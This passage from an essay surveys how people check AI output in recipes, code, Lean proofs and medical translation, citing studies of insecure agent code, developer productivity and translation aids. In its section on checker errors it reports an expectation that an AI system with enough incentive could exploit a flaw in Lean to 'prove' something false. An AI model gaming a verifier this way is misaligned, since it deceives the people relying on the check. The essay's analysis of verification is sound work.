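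These users were experimenting, and they could spot the danger by reading the recipes because they had entered the chemicals themselves. Their posts show that the tool accepted ingredients nobody should eat, but are poor evidence about its ordinary recipes. The tool had produced about 88,300 recipes by the time PAK'nSAVE retired it in March 2025. A recipe for garlic in oil would have been more dangerous to a trusting cook than the ant-poison sandwich, but far fewer people would probably have shared it.

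The best-documented injury is a case of bromide poisoning from a salt substitute. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide could replace chloride, though his doctors thought this probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. He bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

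He went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape. A laboratory test showed high chloride, but bromide can cause a falsely high reading with the common method used. The doctors consulted poison-control specialists and concluded that bromide poisoning was the most likely cause. As he improved, he told them about the salt substitute and his recent acne, tiredness, insomnia and unsteadiness. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He spent three weeks in hospital.

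The doctors never saw his conversation, so nobody can be sure what he asked ChatGPT or what answer he got. When they asked an older version, ChatGPT 3.5, what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The man may have misapplied a statement that was true in chemistry. Either way, following the idea for three months didn't show him that it was wrong, because he blamed his neighbour for his symptoms.

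A third case is less certain. In June 2024, NEWS.am's *Why you can't blindly trust AI* reported that a Reddit user had asked Gemini how to add garlic to a salad dressing without heating it, and had followed the instructions. After three or four days he saw tiny bubbles, which he thought might be part of the process. On the seventh day the bubbles had gone, but he searched the web and learned that the recipe was dangerous because garlic in oil can cause botulism. He concluded that he had grown the bacteria, though he didn't mention a laboratory test, and bubbles can have other causes.

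### Newer models and official advice

Chatbots now give better answers to the salt question. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) asked four chatbots that question, along with five common health questions. None repeated the bromide mistake, but Illingworth criticized the answers for what they left out.

Omissions are as hard to catch in a recipe as in a list of contract clauses, and specialists struggle with them too. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave six people with food-science experience a tool that showed the evidence behind a model's answers, drawn from a database built from more than 155,000 papers. Participants used it to trace several kinds of fault, but couldn't check for a fact missing from both the evidence and their own knowledge.

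In *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, five raters judged five chatbots' answers to questions about vegetarian and vegan diets. They classed 89.7% of DeepSeek's answers as safe, 87.9% of ChatGPT's and 75.9% of Doubao's, the lowest score, though the differences between chatbots were not statistically significant. The raters agreed closely about which answers were safe (0.823, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests that a suitable reader can recognise many potentially unsafe answers, but the person asking may not be able to.

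A model could protect its user by noticing a hazard that the user hasn't mentioned. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) tested 18 models on everyday situations and judged them on whether they warned the user rather than refused, since a model can refuse without understanding the danger. The models had difficulty detecting risks, especially when the situation included a picture. *DailySafe* (2026) used 195 longer conversations with several pictures each and found large differences among 16 models. Both tests cover much more than cooking, so they don't give an error rate for recipes.

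There is less evidence about food safety itself. In *Can Chatbots Develop Food-Safety Programs?*, Hamlett (2026) asked ChatGPT to write a supply-chain checklist, a pest-control programme and an internal audit programme for a food business. The drafts saved time but contained enough inaccuracies to need careful expert review.

Public advisers mostly tell home cooks to get preserving recipes from sources other than AI. Oklahoma State University Extension's *July 2026 FCS Newsletter* (2026) acknowledges that AI-generated recipes look tempting but recommends tested sources, such as the US government's canning guide. This is better advice for a nervous canner than reading the chatbot's recipe more carefully. *Digital Nutrition Care Ecosystem* instead offers five questions for checking nutrition answers, including whether the chatbot gives the same answer again and whether an authoritative source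 agrees. Comparing the answer with a source is the stronger check, because a chatbot can repeat a mistake. The article does not show that the questions reduce misinformation.

### Unsafe recipes by people

Unsafe recipes are much older than chatbots. Digital Journal's *Most cookbooks give bad food safety advice* reports that Chapman, Katrina Levine and their colleagues reviewed 1,497 recipes from 29 bestselling cookbooks. According to Food Poisoning Bulletin, 99.7% of the recipes gave subjective signs that food was done, such as its colour or texture, which do not reliably show that it is safe. The most common sign was cooking time, but the time needed depends on the size of the dish and how cold it was at the start. In Quality Assurance and Food Safety's *Cookbooks fail food safety guidelines*, Chapman says that a study 25 years earlier had similar results.

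The review measured what the recipes contained, not how many readers fell ill. But it shows that a chatbot's failure to give a temperature is no worse than common practice in print. In a fair comparison, the same food-safety specialist would assess both kinds of recipe.

A family's long record of eating a recipe without harm is weaker evidence against a rare hazard than it seems. Suppose a method makes one jar in a thousand poisonous, and a family opens 20 jars a year for 20 years. The chance that all 400 jars are safe is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67%, so about two in three such families could truthfully report that the method had never hurt anyone.

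Recipe writers can make checking easier. Health Canada's voluntary *Safe recipe style guide* (2024) encourages them to include steps such as cooking food to a proper temperature and checking that it has reached it. A user can ask a chatbot to include these steps, but still needs to compare the temperature with an official table because the chatbot may get the number wrong.

### When a trial counts as a check

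Following an instruction is a good way to check it only when failure is visible, prompt and reversible. A knitting pattern meets all three conditions because the knitter soon sees that a sleeve is too wide and can unravel it. Someone who follows bad advice to bleach a silk shirt sees the damage quickly but can't undo it. The damage from bad advice on pruning an apple tree may not show until the next year's crop.

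A failure is visible to users only if they can recognise its cause. The man who ate bromide as a salt substitute had plenty of symptoms but didn't connect them with the bromide. An instruction that someone follows every day for months is especially hard to judge by its results, because much else in their life changes over the same period.

People can sometimes arrange a trial that meets the conditions. The owner of the photographs can run the script on copies, and someone with a stained shirt can try the bleach on a hidden seam. Home canners can't safely run their own trial, so they depend on someone else's. In The Counter's *Can canners still trust the Ball Blue Book*, an adviser explains that a "research tested" canning recipe has gone through a laboratory. The test no longer applies if a cook asks a chatbot to adapt the recipe for larger jars. Oklahoma State University Extension warns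 that even a change in jar size can affect safety.

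## Computer code and formal proofs

Code is safer to try out than a canning recipe, because a programmer can run it on copies and discard them if something goes wrong. *How can we tell when AI is actually the right tool*, by the British civic-technology charity mySociety, sorts tasks by how hard a solution is to produce and how hard it is to verify. It gives coding as an example of work that is hard to do and easy to check, but adds that not all coding fits. How easy a program is to check depends largely on which errors matter, because each way of checking misses different ones.

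### Running, testing, reading and proving

A user can test a program by running it on an input and looking at the result, as the owner of the photographs does with ten copied pictures. Suppose the script names each picture by the time it was taken, to the second. Two pictures from a burst may then get the same name, and on some computers one file will replace the other without warning. The owner would not discover this by testing ten pictures taken on different days.

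A test is a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected answer. Tests take effort to write, but a computer can then repeat hundreds of them whenever the code changes. They cover only the cases somebody thought of. They can also reject correct code. OpenAI warns that tests written to check one particular fix may be too strict for other valid solutions.

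Reading the code can reveal faults that nobody has written a test for. The reader has to know the programming language, and longer programs take longer to read.

A proof can cover every possible input. Someone writes a precise statement of what the program must do, and a computer checks a chain of logical steps showing that the code always does it. If a requirement is missing from the statement, the proof doesn't cover it.

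### A function that passes its tests

Suppose the owner now asks a chatbot for a website where relatives can look at the pictures. One part of the program, in the language Python, fetches a picture by name:

```
def open_photo(name):
    return open("photos/" + name, "rb").read()
```

The function adds the requested file name to the folder name, "photos/", and returns the contents of the file at that path. It passes both tests the owner writes. A request for beach.jpg returns the picture of the beach, and a request for a picture that doesn't exist produces an error.

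In a file name, two dots and a slash mean "go up one folder", so a stranger who requests ../passwords.txt will receive the password file stored next to the photo folder, if there is one. A third test could check that a request for a file outside the folder is refused, but only someone who knew this trick would think to write it. An experienced programmer would probably notice the flaw in a two-line function but might miss it in a two-thousand-line program. Accepting only names on a list of the pictures would fix it.

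This code is functionally correct for the relatives, who ask only for pictures. To be secure, it must also safely handle every input an attacker might choose. If one request in a billion exposes the passwords, random tests will almost never find it, but an attacker who knows about that request will try it first.

The owner can check how the website looks without being a programmer. They can open it on a phone and a laptop and see whether the pictures line up. They can also create an account, log in, and confirm that a wrong password doesn't work.

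Two versions of the site could behave identically in all these trials. One stores every password exactly as the relative typed it. The other stores only a scrambled form, called a hash, then scrambles each login attempt the same way and compares the result with the stored hash. If somebody steals the first version's stored file, they can read the passwords and try them on the relatives' email accounts.

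The site's owner can do one partial check by clicking "forgot my password". If the site emails them their old password, it is storing passwords in a recoverable form, which is a serious fault. If it sends a link for choosing a new password instead, the owner learns very little, because a badly built site can do that too.

### How often working code is insecure

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) measured how often coding agents, which are models that write and run code over many steps, leave security holes like the one in the photo function. The researchers started from 150 real vulnerabilities and set three tasks for each: filling in a function, writing a file and building a whole project. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether it was secure.

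The six agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at only 25.1%, and the others ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. Roughly two-thirds or more of Fable 5's working programs therefore failed the security tests.

These percentages don't apply to AI-written code in general, because the tasks came from places where real programs had security holes. But on tasks like these, a user who sees that the program works still knows little about whether it is secure.

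*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) cites an early finding that roughly 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions in security-relevant situations were vulnerable, and notes that later studies of programmers using such tools partly disagreed. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (December 2025) reported exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of the functionally correct code that agents wrote. Its tasks differed from those in the October 2026 test, so the two results can't show whether security is improving. Both show that the newer agents, which usually write working code, still often make it insecure when nobody asks for security.

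Agents can write tests for their own code, but they may overlook the same cases in both. *DualGauge* (2025) scores function and security together and now covers models as recent as Opus 4.7. It found that agents that revised their work submitted it once their own tests passed. The agent OpenHands trailed Codex, another agent using the same model, and the gap was up to six percentage points wider on the Python problems where OpenHands revised its work. The tasks supplied no existing project or tests, so agents may do better in a well-tested project.

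### Making a program's behaviour visible

The effort of checking code also depends on the programmer's tools. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) had 17 people, mostly students, judge code from AI models that were much weaker than today's. Eight used an editor with live programming, which shows the values a program computes beside each line and updates them after every edit. The other nine had to run the code themselves and add a command for each intermediate value they wanted to see.

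In one task, the code had to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. All five AI suggestions were wrong. Three of the nine people without the live display accepted a suggestion that mishandled ties. One of them never ran it, and another relied partly on a code comment about resolving ties alphabetically, which the code didn't do. Five of the eight people with the display found the fault by noticing that two pairs had the same count.

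The other task was to calculate statistics from a table of dogs, and two of the five suggestions were correct. Three people without the display ran out of time before they finished judging the suggestions. Everyone with the display judged them correctly in both tasks. All six failures were in the group without the display, but the groups were so small that, on each task, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in five (p = 0.206).

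The evidence that the display changed how people checked is stronger. In the dog task, people typically spent 14% of their time looking at the list of suggestions with the display and 30% without it, and those with the display reported less effort and frustration. In terms of the earlier rule, live programming reduced c, the time and effort a check takes, and may have raised d, the chance of finding an error. Live programming works best on small, self-contained programs, and it shows only what happens on the inputs the programmer supplies.

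### Whether AI saves programmers time

A tool that writes code in seconds may still slow a programmer down if understanding and correcting the code takes long enough. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI's overall effect on developers' speed, run at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

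In one trial, developers expected AI to reduce the time they spent on tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated a 20% reduction, but tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI. The trial compared total times, so the slowdown can't be attributed to checking alone, but the result suggests that programmers are poor judges of how AI tools affect the time their work takes.

An earlier trial with 96 Google engineers had the opposite result. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, estimated that AI features made engineers about 21% faster on one complex task, though with a wide margin of error. The Google engineers all did the same task, whereas METR's developers chose tasks from projects they already knew well and so may have had less to gain from AI.

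METR's finding that AI slowed developers down is now out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both estimates were too uncertain to exclude a small slowdown, but METR thinks the true saving is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the trial missed some of the work on which AI helps most.

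Company records give better evidence about code review itself. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, comparing early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents increased the number of lines of code written by 30%. There was no statistically significant increase in completed software tasks, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

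Chen and Stratton attribute much of this gap to code review, in which one programmer reads another's changes before they go into use. After firms adopted agents, they could produce code faster than their staff could approve it. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of the changes.

### When the tests pass and the reviewer objects

Reviewers may have good reasons to reject code that has passed its tests. METR (2026) studied this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects, with automatic tests for checking a model's solutions. Four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) without being told whether a person or a model had written each one.

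METR concluded that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which makes later changes harder. Others broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the original problem.

When the maintainers reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, they approved only 68%. METR allowed for this inconsistency in its estimate of one half. A rejection can reflect a reviewer's taste as well as a fault in the code, so even expert review isn't a firm ground truth for code quality.

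The agents also had only one attempt at each problem, while a human programmer can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and each newer Claude model tended to have less serious faults than the one before. Maintainers might therefore reject a much smaller share today. The study still shows how far a test score can overstate how much code is ready to use.

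### More code than anyone can read

Agents now take on jobs that produce far more code than a typical patch. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

In a hypothetical example, an agent writes 4,000 lines of code for a task that would take a skilled person 30 hours, with a 50% chance of success. A careful reviewer who reads 250 lines an hour needs 16 hours to read everything. The attempt saves the user 30 hours if the code is good and nothing if they have to start again, so it saves 15 hours on average. Since that is less than the review takes, the user would do better to write the program themselves.

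If the user could instead spend two hours on tests that separated good attempts from bad ones, they would save 13 hours on average. But those tests might not cover security, and nobody would have read the code.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, puts the problem into a simple model:

H_verify ≥ c_v × E

The human effort spent on checking (H_verify) is at least the number of decisions in the task (E) times the minimum effort per decision (c_v). A more trustworthy agent lowers c_v, but a task with twice as many decisions still needs twice as much checking. Errors also accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time.

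Liang acknowledges that the model assumes this straight-line relationship without proving it. Automatic tests and formal proofs are the main exception, since a computer can do the checking without more human effort. Users can also read selectively. On the family website, the lines that handle passwords deserve more attention than the lines that choose the background colour. But the hole was in the photo function, which would probably look harmless.

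### Proofs that a computer can check

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write such proofs, and a part of it called the kernel checks every step. The check doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof or whether they are trustworthy.

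A proof from November 2026 is an example of what this kind of check can settle. It concerns a 2009 conjecture by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about polynomials, which are formulas built by adding and multiplying. Their polynomials take n inputs, each 0 or 1, and always give a value between 0 and 1. The degree d is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any term. The influence of an input is, roughly, how much the value tends to change when that input flips.

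According to the conjecture, if the value varies by a reasonable amount overall, at least one input must have an influence of at least 1 divided by some fixed power of d, no matter how many inputs there are. If it is true, a quantum computer usually can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

David Turturean used a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence and an unreleased Anthropic model to find a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, showing that some input has an influence of about 1/d⁶ or more. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he hadn't yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone through it and understood it. He had reason to be careful, since he had blogged in 2019 about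 an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, have since explained the argument in four main steps, giving up some precision for clarity.

The Lean certificate shows that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the conjecture. If someone had accidentally allowed the bound on influence to shrink as n grew, the statement would look almost the same and Lean would accept a valid proof of it, but it would be a much weaker result that mathematicians have long known.

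### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the mathematics blog Xena, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is wrong, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice that mistake because nobody could prove the false statement, but a mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous.

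In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a valid formal proof of the wrong statement. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis wrote a version that seemed to require the sum of the primes minus the even number to be zero. But when Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the answer is 0, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfied this version for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. The statement was not Goldbach's conjecture, but it was true, so six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof.

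Reading the statement usually takes much less work than reading the proof. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the AI proof of the hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. People can know that the result holds without reading every line, provided that the statement is right and the kernel works.

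However, some statements are themselves long because they depend on definitions that Lean's trusted library doesn't yet contain. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very large theorem about symmetry, whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of some of the groups. Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. To compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

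A reader also has to check that the Lean code concerns the result they care about. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* at the time that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs so far. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, Xena counted about 38 for which the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

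Even when the statement is right, the formal proof may follow a different route from the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow, and that a Lean check of an AI translation doesn't guarantee that the written argument is correct. This matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse its methods. Someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can rely on a valid formal proof of the right statement.

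### Errors in the checker

The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes one that came to light in July, when someone published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted the disproof because the kernel was missing a check. An older version of an independent checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of receiving a report.

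In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduced a kernel that Claude had written and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but not in the software that turns it into a running program. The team therefore also made a version in a second programming language, Rust, because that version is unlikely to have the same faults. Users can now check a proof with several kernels.

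According to Aaronson, by November 2026 mathematicians had retracted several AI results that lacked Lean certificates but none that had them. He still expects that an AI system with enough incentive could exploit a flaw in Lean to "prove" something false, and he wants developers to fix the remaining problems urgently.

Formal proof can also make ordinary software safer. The owner of the family website could ask for a proof that the photo function never returns a file from outside the photo folder, whatever name a visitor requests. That would rule out the trick with the two dots on every input, which no set of tests can do. The proof wouldn't stop a stranger from guessing a relative's password, because it covers only which files the function returns. An owner who can't read Lean would also need someone else to confirm what the proved statement means.

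## Translation for people who read only one of the languages

Most people who ask for a translation can't read one of the two texts, so they can't compare them. Bilingual readers can, and they can spot a wrong date without writing a new translation. *LLM’s Verification Problem* is too pessimistic about these readers when it classes translation as almost as hard to check as to do, on the grounds that a thorough check means translating the passage again.

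### Fluency and faithfulness

Researchers distinguish a translation's fluency, which is how well it reads in the new language, from its adequacy or faithfulness, which is how much of the original meaning it keeps. A reader can judge fluency from the translation alone but must understand both texts to judge faithfulness.

Suppose a doctor writes "Do not take this medicine with food", which in Spanish is "No tome este medicamento con comida." If translation software drops the "No", the patient reads an instruction to take the medicine with food. The sentence is grammatical and sounds like ordinary medical advice, so a patient who reads only Spanish has no reason to doubt it. An error that changes a dose from 5 ml to 15 ml would be just as hard to notice.

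A bilingual editor would catch both errors by comparing the two versions. The doctor knows what the instruction should say but can't read the Spanish, though a careful doctor could notice that the 5 has become a 15. The patient can tell whether the Spanish is clumsy, but not whether it matches what the doctor wrote.

Readers may take good style as a sign of accuracy. According to *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025), clumsy wording tends to lower people's trust more than errors of meaning do, although errors of meaning can mislead them more. *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* (2026) cites an evaluation of 400 translations by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Raters generally found the translations readable, but some translations contained potentially harmful errors.

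Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. Each visitor read four short Spanish messages with English translations, two of which were faulty, and chose which of two pictures matched each message. One faulty translation turned "Pisé letras" ("I stepped on letters") into "Write letters". For that message, the correct picture showed lettering on a floor, and the other showed handwritten notes on a wall.

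Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every kind of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not changes in meaning. Those with no Spanish noticed neither, although other English speakers had recognised the clumsy wording when asked to judge fluency. Misleading translations made visitors with little or no Spanish choose the wrong picture more often, but didn't significantly reduce their confidence. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these visitors often relied on a translation because they didn't know what else to do, not because they believed it was correct.

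### Translating back

The doctor can use a translation program to turn the Spanish back into English. If the "no" is missing, the program will probably return "Take this medicine with food", and the doctor will see the mistake. This check takes seconds and requires no Spanish. But the second translation can hide an error in the first or add one of its own.

For example, the doctor may write "Your discharge is on Friday", meaning that the patient can go home then. The Spanish word for this is "alta". If the program chooses "descarga", which means unloading or an electrical discharge, translating it back into English may still give "discharge". The English then matches the original even though the Spanish makes no sense to the patient.

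Translating text back into English can also make a correct translation look wrong. "Call your doctor" correctly becomes "Llame a su médico", but "su" can mean "your", "his" or "her", so the program may translate it back as "Call his doctor". A doctor who sees this may reject the correct translation.

Translating back doesn't help the patient, who would only get another text in English, which they can't read. The tenant has the original letter and can compare translations from two programs. Disagreement suggests an error and is a reason to ask for help, but agreement is weaker evidence that both are correct.

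### Scores, highlights and questions

A quality estimation program reads the original and the translation and predicts how a human judge would rate the translation. It doesn't need a correct translation for comparison. Some programs give only a single score, so the doctor can't see what is wrong. Others highlight suspected errors in the Spanish text, which the doctor can't read.

Automatic scores can also be badly wrong. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic rankings of translation systems with human judgments. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first automatically for English into Egyptian Arabic, but human raters gave it 3.2 points out of 100. Its developers had trained it using automatic scores, which may have inflated its rank. Systems also tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety. Any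 reader in Cairo would notice this error, but quality estimation programs would probably miss it.

A more informative method is to ask questions about the text. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, use a language model to write questions about the original English. The model answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the translation after another program has turned it back into English. Different answers suggest an error. The overall score is

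score = (1/N) × Σ D(answer from the original, answer from the version translated back)

Here N is the number of questions and D is the similarity of each pair of answers, where 1 means identical. Suppose the doctor's instruction also says to take 5 ml twice a day, and the model generates questions about how much to take, how often, and whether to take it with food. If the only error is the missing "no", the first two pairs match and the third doesn't, so the score is about 0.67. The doctor should read the three pairs of answers instead, because the average gives the dangerous mismatch no extra weight.

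AskQE has the same weaknesses as translating back. Ki and colleagues expect a good translation program to hide few errors when it translates back and, at worst, to add some that make users too cautious. That is plausible for a missing "no", but less so for an ambiguous word like "discharge", which can be translated in the wrong sense and still come back as "discharge".

The AskQE paper tests its method on medical texts by simulating a user who accepts or rejects each translation, then comparing those decisions with professional translators' assessments. The best version of AskQE made the right decision 75.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% to 68.9% for other automatic methods. But a simple rule with a threshold of five mismatched answers scored 74.2%. The model wrote only about 3.4 questions per passage, so this rule can rarely have rejected a translation. Its high score suggests that most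 of the translations were acceptable and that a user who accepted them all would have done nearly as well.

### Doctors judging Chinese translations

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested two of these aids on 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. The doctors saw 28 sentences from real emergency-department discharge instructions. Google Translate had translated each sentence into Chinese, and three bilingual doctors had judged each translation's accuracy and risk to a patient. Mehandru and colleagues deliberately included many sentences likely to be mistranslated.

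The doctors first decided without help whether they would give each translation to a patient, and said how confident they were. They then judged the same sentences again with one of the two aids. Thirty doctors saw a quality estimate, shown as one of three labels ranging from "consistent" with the original to preserving "only some" of its meaning. The other 35 saw the Chinese translated back into English.

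On the main measure, doctors gained points for correct decisions and lost points for wrong ones, in proportion to their confidence. Quality labels raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6. Translating back made no significant difference overall (7.9 before and 8.6 after), but it exposed dangerous errors much better than the labels did.

| Subject of the sentence | Risk from the translation | Right decision with translating back | Right decision with quality labels |
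|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Draining a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Avoiding ibuprofen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Much of this difference comes from the labels. Nine translations carried a moderate or greater risk, and the program gave only two of them its lowest label. It rated two others as consistent with the original and the remaining five, including both high-risk ones, as keeping most of the meaning. Knowing that a translation keeps most of the meaning doesn't help much if the missing part is a dose. The labels were better at helping doctors accept adequate translations.

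A hospital worried mainly about dangerous errors would therefore have more reason to use back-translation, even though its overall score was lower. The evidence covers only 28 sentences, one language pair and an older version of Google Translate. The doctors also assumed that an interpreter had already explained the instructions, so they may have been more willing to hand over an imperfect translation.

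### Deciding whether to share a translation

*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) compared four aids for judging translations in a study of 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish. Participants imagined passing official COVID-19 advice to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. They decided whether each of 20 translations was safe to share or needed a bilingual reviewer, first without help and then with one of the aids. Bilingual annotators had classed half the translations as safe, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

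People made the right decision 76.5% of the time with a table of questions and answers like those in AskQE, 71.6% with a translation back into their own language, 69.3% with a language model's written assessment, and 64.7% with highlighted errors. All of these except the highlights significantly improved on people's unaided decisions. The difference between the question table and translating back was too small to rule out chance.

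The question table's lead over the highlights also calls for some caution, because the people assigned to the question table scored higher even before they saw any aid. They scored 0.282 on a measure combining accuracy and confidence, compared with 0.156 for those assigned to the highlights.

People rated the written assessments as helpful as the other two successful aids. But the assessments more often led them to abandon a correct decision, in 13.3% of cases, compared with 7.2% for back-translation and 7.8% for the question table. A doctor can compare a back-translation such as "Take this medicine with food" with the original, but has to trust an assessment that the translation is "mostly accurate".

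With most of the aids, participants were better at recognising good translations than at catching bad ones. A model created the errors by altering correct translations, so real mistakes may be harder or easier to find. Even with the best aid, people made the wrong decision almost one time in four, so none of the four aids replaces a bilingual reader for instructions that could injure someone if mistranslated.

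### Accuracy by language

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from multilingual web pages is much weaker for languages with few such pages, which researchers call low-resource languages.

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's translation software with professional translators on 34 discharge instructions from a children's hospital in Seattle. Other professional translators graded 148 sections in each language without knowing who or what had translated them. The table shows the share of sections with an error that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

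| Language | Software | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

One translation used "test tube" for a feeding tube in an instruction to parents to check its position before each feed. Another contained a warning about "changes in poetry" after surgery instead of changes in sensation. Parents might recognise these as mistakes, but they could not tell from another translation that the instruction to take rescue medication was missing.

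The software's Spanish was less fluent than the professionals' but conveyed the content about as well, so awkward style can also make readers distrust a faithful translation. Its Somali scored badly on both fluency and faithfulness, so the awkward style at least gives readers some warning of errors.

The hospital chose specialised translation software over a language model because it was worried about hallucinations. Language models have done well in Spanish. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), Spanish-speaking doctors and medical interpreters judged Claude Sonnet's translations of 100 instructions to be accurate. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested tools from September 2024 on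 Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Professional translators found potentially harmful errors from Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot but none from ChatGPT-4. The test used only four instructions, so it could easily have missed rare errors.

Broader tests show that models are improving quickly in low-resource languages. In *M-GATE* (2026), the average score for these languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 across successive models, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. The average for languages with plenty of training text rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because it had less room to improve.

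The choice of model matters much more in some languages than in others. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tested models on translation through sequences of languages. On the African and South American sequences, Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4 and the next-best model scored 43.7. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 90 on sequences of better-resourced languages. Errors can build up over a sequence, so these scores don't measure the accuracy of a single translation.

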